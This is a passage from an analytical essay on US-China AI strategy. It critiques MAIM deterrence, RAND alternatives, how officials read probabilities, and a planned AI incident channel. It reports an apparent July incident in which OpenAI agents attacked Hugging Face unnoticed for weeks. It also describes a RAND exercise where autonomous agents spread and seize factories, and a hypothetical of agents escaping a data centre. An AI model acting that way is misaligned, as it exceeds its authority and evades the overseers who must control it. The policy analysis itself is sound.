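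Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they argue that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not a state adopts MAIM. Agencies spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when little is at stake, and they will do so in such a race too.

This fairly answers the view that dropping MAIM would make rivals easier to observe, and it refutes the claim that governments might not bother to look. But it doesn't show that governments would understand what they found. American analysts had the reports of calcium shipments from Bitterfeld in 1947 and still misjudged the Soviet bomb programme.

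The reply also assumes that states would resort to sabotage anyway. If they wouldn't, then a policy of sabotage turns a false alarm that might have led to more spending or more spying into a reason to attack. In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put rough probabilities on the steps, taking the United States as the leader:

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it hold |
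|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying all three probabilities gives his estimate of the chance that MAIM will operate as predicted, about 25 per cent. The first two alone give a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, serious sabotage is less likely than not. Announcing a policy of sabotage could then create a new danger as well as bring order to an existing one.

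A commenter who defended MAIM under an earlier article by its critics conceded more directly that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter thought this was not yet a problem, because security was so bad and there were so few frontier data centres. That sounds right for seeing the largest sites, but it is less convincing for seeing what goes on inside them.

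### Where the red line is

A red line is an act that would trigger a response. Hendrycks's main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. He regards this as a bid for dominance because it could turn a small lead into a very large one.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast the automation of AI research with a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for anything else. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a developer could move towards full automation in steps that are each too small to justify sabotage, a tactic known as salami slicing. It could also keep one person to approve each day's experiments and claim that the research was not fully automated.

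David Abecassis raised related problems in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives only his own views. A model that its developer trains to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a limit on dangerous research may also restrict ordinary products. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do. They can also improve a model considerably after training it, so a finding that it is safe may soon be out of date.

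Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line needn't be precise to deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly how devastating it would have to be. Laws with undefined words such as "reasonable" still restrain people. If all other communication fails, a state can use an early and mild act of sabotage to show its rival that it has crossed a line.

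They are right that vague threats sometimes work, but the cyber example is unusually favourable to their case. Suppose a state would gain 10 from blacking out a rival's power grid and lose 1,000 if the rival retaliated with nuclear weapons. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of nuclear retaliation is above 1 per cent. With MAIM the proportions are reversed, because the project may bring lasting dominance, while the mildest threats put only the project itself at risk. The legal example of "reasonable" also differs, since courts can hear evidence before they decide what the word means and a government that suspects a foreign laboratory has no court to settle the question.

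The same American threat also makes MAIM harder to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If this ambiguity deters attacks on American power stations, it may also deter Chinese leaders from sabotaging American data centres.

Even an agreed definition of a recursion would be hard to apply from outside. To tell whether AI systems are doing research alone, an intelligence agency would need to know what the AI agents are doing and who instructs them. It couldn't learn that from chip counts or electricity use. After the July attack on Hugging Face, investigators with OpenAI's own records took weeks to establish how many agents took part. A rival's intelligence agency would have much less access and would be looking for something subtler.

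### How much time there is

Abecassis also thinks a red line at the start of a recursion leaves too little room for error. If the recursion produced a decisive advantage within days or weeks, rivals might not identify it before it ended. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the process taking months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time.

Nobody has seen a complete recursion, so those projections can't settle the matter. Rivals would also have less time to respond than the recursion's full length, because they would learn of it only after it started. Suppose an agency needs two months to notice the change and one to confirm it, and its government then needs a month to decide. A six-month recursion would leave two months for sabotage to take effect, while a three-month recursion would finish before the decision. Delaney notes that a very slow recursion causes a different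 problem for MAIM, because rivals might keep up and have no reason to attack. The proposal therefore works best if progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but still leaves it time to respond.

If a recursion proves too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections and other verification to support earlier red lines. They think verification can develop gradually once the threat of sabotage has given states a reason to want it. The original proposal also says the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections.

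Abecassis finds this circular. A state would threaten a project for crossing a line, but it couldn't tell whether the project had crossed the line without the inspections that the threat was supposed to obtain. The state could avoid this problem by threatening projects that refuse inspections, since a refusal is easy to see. But it would then be threatening projects it had no evidence against, and Abecassis expects governments to resist that as blackmail. The authors' reply therefore describes how verification could strengthen deterrence once inspections are in place, but not how the first inspectors would get in.

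He suggests putting the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. This suits what agencies can observe. If an agreement banned sites above a certain size, any larger site would break the rules, and analysts wouldn't have to guess its purpose. But such a line would stop many harmless uses of AI, and agencies could still miss sites below about 10 megawatts.

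### Whether the threat would stop anyone

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary that appeared within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a believable threat would deter a state. A state that carries on and suffers sabotage loses much the same thing as one that gives up its project, so it might as well try. In the earlier formula, this is the case where P is zero and the state risks only what it has spent.

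Fear of the rival makes deterrence harder still. If a state expects that giving up would let the rival win, and values that outcome at −50 instead of zero, the punishment needed when a is 0.9 rises from 20 to about 76. Under MAIM, the rival is supposed to hold back too, because it faces the same threat. Each side's restraint then depends on its confidence that it could detect and stop the other, so all of Arnold's doubts apply here too.

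Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't give up. Repeated sabotage would push the state towards less risky methods. Protecting the project would divert money and effort from research. A state that hardened its sites and rejected every demand for transparency would also reveal its hostile intentions.

This is a reasonable case that sabotage can slow a rival down, which is a weaker claim than that it can deter one. The little evidence available also points to delay. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which sabotage, or even physical strikes, halted AI development. But players don't face real retaliation, and he acknowledges that the sample is small.

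The claim that hardened data centres are evidence of hostile intentions is weaker. A state that fears sabotage will protect its data centres whether it wants to dominate the world or just keep its computers running, and companies protect theirs against ordinary thieves. Hardening is about as likely without hostile intentions as with them, so it is very weak evidence of hostility.

Wildeford and Delaney also worry that states would struggle to tell who was behind an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a project can be too risky to start even if nobody would learn who sabotaged it. That is true of the risk, but it is hard to reconcile with their hope that early sabotage will serve as a message. Large training runs often break down anyway, so a developer might mistake a covert attack for an equipment failure. It might also blame the wrong country.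 In either case, it wouldn't learn which line it had crossed.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and claims that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player would gain by changing only their own. That seems too strong, because Debs and Monteiro's model of a similar contest does have an equilibrium, though one that includes mistaken attacks.

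### Alternatives proposed in 2026

RAND researchers spent early 2026 developing policies that need less certainty about a rival's progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats his earlier warning that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one state complete control.

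Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also invest enough to avoid falling far behind, watch foreign programmes closely, and make its own society and computing harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience first, along with defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Karl Mueller also co-authored the first RAND critique.

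A state that plans to withstand an attack doesn't have to decide when a foreign project has become intolerable, so a wrong estimate is less likely to start a war. It still needs good intelligence to choose its defences. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing and dispersing parts of its own, but if China did the same, each country would learn less about the other. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat some of these precautions as signs of aggression, so a country that followed RAND's advice could alarm one that believed in MAIM.

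Much depends on what Chinese leaders think, which these authors have to infer. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney gives 70 per cent because he expects China to grow more alarmed as AI improves. He also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts are wrong, China might collect accurate reports about American AI and still miss their significance.

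Mazarr also predicted that the first AI-related emergencies might come within months, through misuse or models that caused harm by themselves. The July attack on Hugging Face fits that prediction, but it fits MAIM's assumptions less well. Although the MAIM proposal also expresses concern about loss of control, deterrence works by influencing people's decisions, and nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. A foreign threat might have persuaded the company to run fewer risky tests or watch them more closely. Once the agents had begun, the threat couldn't have made OpenAI stop an attack it didn't know about.

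## How officials act on uncertain reports

In the models of preventive attack, a government decides whether to act by comparing a probability with a threshold. Real officials may also respond to how an analyst words the report, whom they have met, and how frightened they are.

### Numbers instead of words

Intelligence agencies have often avoided stating probabilities as numbers. The analysts behind a 2007 American estimate explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone percentages. The usual worry is that an official who reads "65 per cent" will mistake a judgement for a measurement and act too readily.

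In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested how 407 national security officials at two American military colleges respond to probabilities given in words or numbers. About 62 per cent were US officers, such as lieutenant colonels and colonels, and the rest were civilian officials or foreign officers. The main group of 208 read three invented cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some, chosen at random, read the probabilities in words and the others in numbers. For example, the hostages were either "likely" to be at the suspected location or had a 65 per cent chance of being there. The officials then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

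A second group of 199 officials read only the version of the hostage case with middling odds. The researchers also gave the three cases to 1,458 members of the public.

| Group | Cases | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| Main group of officials | All | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Main group of officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
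| Second group of officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |
| Members of the public | All | −0.45 |

Numbers did not make any group consistently keener to act, which counts against the agencies' worry. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is weaker. In the main group, only one of the nine combinations of case and odds showed a significant drop in support for acting. If numbers had no effect, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one such result about 37 per cent of the time. But the second group reacted to the same case in much the same way. Their average support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11, each a change of about half a standard deviation. The effect is probably real for the hostage rescue, but it might not extend to a decision about a rival's AI.

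One possible reason for the drop is that a vague word lets readers pick the probability that suits them. On the official American scale, "likely" covers 55 to 80 per cent. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to attack, suppose that stopping a dangerous project would prevent a loss of 60 instead of 100. The government should then attack only if the probability that the project exists is above 67 per cent. Ministers for and against attacking could both cite an estimate of "likely", but an estimate of 60 per cent would support only those against.

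Friedman and colleagues point out that it is sometimes right to act on incomplete information, for example when operators can stop a suspect AI by switching off their own computers.

In another experiment, officials and members of the public estimated probabilities themselves, and those who had to use numbers were more overconfident than those who used words. The effect was largest among the least accurate participants. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that officials tend to be overconfident anyway. An agency that switches to numbers should therefore probably train its analysts at the same time.

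### Leaders and agencies look at different evidence

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judge a rival's intentions, using British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions of the rival's leaders and on evidence that fitted their existing beliefs. Agencies concentrated on the rival's military capabilities, which they had the staff and equipment to track. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, for instance, did much to change his view of Soviet intentions, while American agencies continued to emphasise Soviet military power.

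Estimates of AI could easily divide people in the same way. An agency might judge China's intentions from its chips and data centres, although these are weak evidence of what its leaders want. The president might rely on his impression of Xi Jinping, whom he was about to meet for a fourth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Even an accurate impression could be a poor guide to Chinese AI, because Xi may not know what every Chinese laboratory is doing. A leader could not form such an impression of an AI that acts outside its operator's authority, because there is no person to meet.

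### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of AI crisis exercises called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Ten to sixteen people role-play a meeting of the president's senior national security advisers. Each exercise lasts two hours, and the players don't prepare for it.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last group consisted entirely of people with government experience.

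The organisers told the players that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | What they wanted from China |
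|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing; China would be the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| An AI outside human control | Lock down networks quickly so that it couldn't spread | Immediate, close cooperation |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for help with a runaway AI. The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

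They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Without an answer, they leaned towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. Uncertainty can therefore lead officials to act when they think waiting will result in deaths, even if they would ask for more information in a calmer situation.

In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the organisers told the players that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking control of factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their motives. Many players thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible.

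The players asked for several things that they thought the government lacked:

- a fast way to trace an AI to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack
- the ability to capture a copy of the AI and study it
- a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them
- backup systems for critical infrastructure
- a response plan written before the crisis
- a better understanding of what an uncontrolled AI might want and how to communicate with it

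Private companies employ most of the people who could do the technical work, and the owners of the affected networks hold the records. The players thought the government would have to depend on both.

The exercise made the players' task easier in one respect, by giving them a definite and correct answer after a week. Tracing the July attack on Hugging Face took about a week even though both companies cooperated, and rival governments might still be arguing after that long.

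An exercise like this is good at finding gaps in preparation. If experienced officials can't say who has the authority to switch off a fleet of robots, they probably won't know in a real crisis either. But the exercise can't show how likely a real government is to go to war with China over a cyberattack. The players faced no consequences, and the organisers chose the scenario because they wanted to study loss of control. The players in each group also influenced one another, so the results are closer to four observations than to 50. Smith and colleagues say they would need many more runs to judge which policies are best.

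RAND has used the format for other scenarios, including the "Two Moonshots" scenario that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. Having more exercises and players makes it easier to see which gaps players notice repeatedly, but their choices are still not a forecast.

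### How big a lead would allow a slowdown

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most powerful AI. He argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead", according to the passage Qian quotes in her reply. The limit on American safety policy would therefore depend on an estimate of a rival's AI.

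A simple version of the calculation assumes that both countries normally progress at the same speed. American developers then slow to a fraction *r* of that speed, and Chinese developers carry on as before:

months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (1 − *r*)

If the leader slowed AI development to half speed, a six-month lead would last a year. But tests of a single Chinese model in 2026 gave estimates of its lag ranging from two to eight months, so the lead could last from four to sixteen months. A government that wanted to be nearly certain of staying ahead would have to plan for about four months. Better measurement could therefore allow a longer slowdown even if the best estimate of the lead stayed the same.

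The calculation also assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

Qian doubts that any measured lead would be enough. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that the United States should first get further ahead and would then be more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from American policies towards China that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Amodei also wants the lead to be as large as possible.

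Qian thinks this happens because people treat China's other strengths as signs that it will soon catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and what Chinese AI developers lack is advanced chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though people point to well-known researchers who have returned to China. She argues that people mistake resources for useful capabilities, stated ambitions for achievements, and a few examples for the general pattern.

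Some of her evidence is ambiguous. She notes that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. This could mean that DeepSeek is too small to catch up, or that it needs far fewer people to build a comparable model. Her account of what people in Washington think is based largely on conversations and her reading of policy, so it doesn't show how common those views are.

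Governments also have reasonable grounds for wanting a margin. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Tests can't rule out a strong unreleased model, and a government that slowed down too much might discover its mistake only after losing the lead. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also thought China was probably "many years behind" in chips. A country can lead by years in chips but only by months in models, so an official who used the wrong lead to decide how much to slow down would get a very different answer.

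Qian's criticism applies better to people who want a larger lead before they slow down than to Amodei's rule. His rule allows some slowing even with a two-month lead, but it doesn't specify how much of the lead to use up, and using any conflicts with keeping the lead as large as possible. A government could check her claim by announcing in advance which tests it would use, what lead it would require and how much margin it wanted. If the tests then showed that lead and officials asked for a bigger one without new evidence, she would be right about them.

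### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have also tried to reduce the danger of misreading each other. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But that November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials began exploring an emergency channel again in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

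Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the United States and China held the first round of a new AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a separate channel for AI incidents. In the announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

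When the channel was announced, the White House didn't specify who would run it or which incidents would trigger its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that there was no starting date and no agreement on what information to share. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as possible subjects. In November he said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

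It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gave the date as the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported.

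A working channel could matter most in a case like the first half of the RAND exercise. Suppose agents running in a Chinese data centre break into the computers of an American hospital. American investigators can see where the traffic comes from, but not whether anyone ordered the attack. They could send the times and network addresses through the channel to Chinese officials, who would ask the company that runs the data centre to check its records. If the company found that its agents had escaped its control, it could stop them, and the Chinese government could send back logs for the Americans to compare with their own.

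Some invented figures illustrate how useful those logs might be. Suppose that treating an accident as a Chinese attack would do the United States 100 units of harm, and treating a Chinese attack as an accident would do 40. Retaliation makes sense only if the probability that Beijing ordered the attack is above 100 ÷ 140, or about 71 per cent. Suppose also that China would supply convincing logs in half of all accidents, but could fake them for only 5 per cent of the attacks it had ordered.

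| Probability of a deliberate attack before the request | If convincing logs arrive | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23% | 85% |
| 60% | 13% | 74% |

In the first row, the logs prevent a retaliation that would otherwise have happened. In the second, requesting the logs leads to a retaliation if China doesn't supply them, because the Americans would not have retaliated at 60 per cent, but the missing logs raise their estimate above the threshold. A simple denial would change little, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too.

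Logs may be missing for an innocent reason. OpenAI missed signs of its agents' behaviour for weeks, and a government can't pass on what a company hasn't noticed or reported. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. In the US, Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is planning a reporting system. Each country would probably also need technical staff to examine the evidence quickly.

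The two governments would then have to agree on when to call. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would bring earlier warnings but many more calls, and officials who received dozens of minor reports might be slow to react to an important one. Under Chan's, the first call might come only after people had been hurt and their government was under pressure to respond.

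If the AI channel isn't ready in time, officials could try the existing military contacts. The Korea Times reported that American and Chinese defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November. Those officials could pass on a warning, but they would still need an AI company's records to show that an attack was an accident.

Secrecy may be the hardest problem. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. As with inspections, evidence detailed enough to reassure the other country could also expose secrets, so a government might withhold logs that would clear it of blame.
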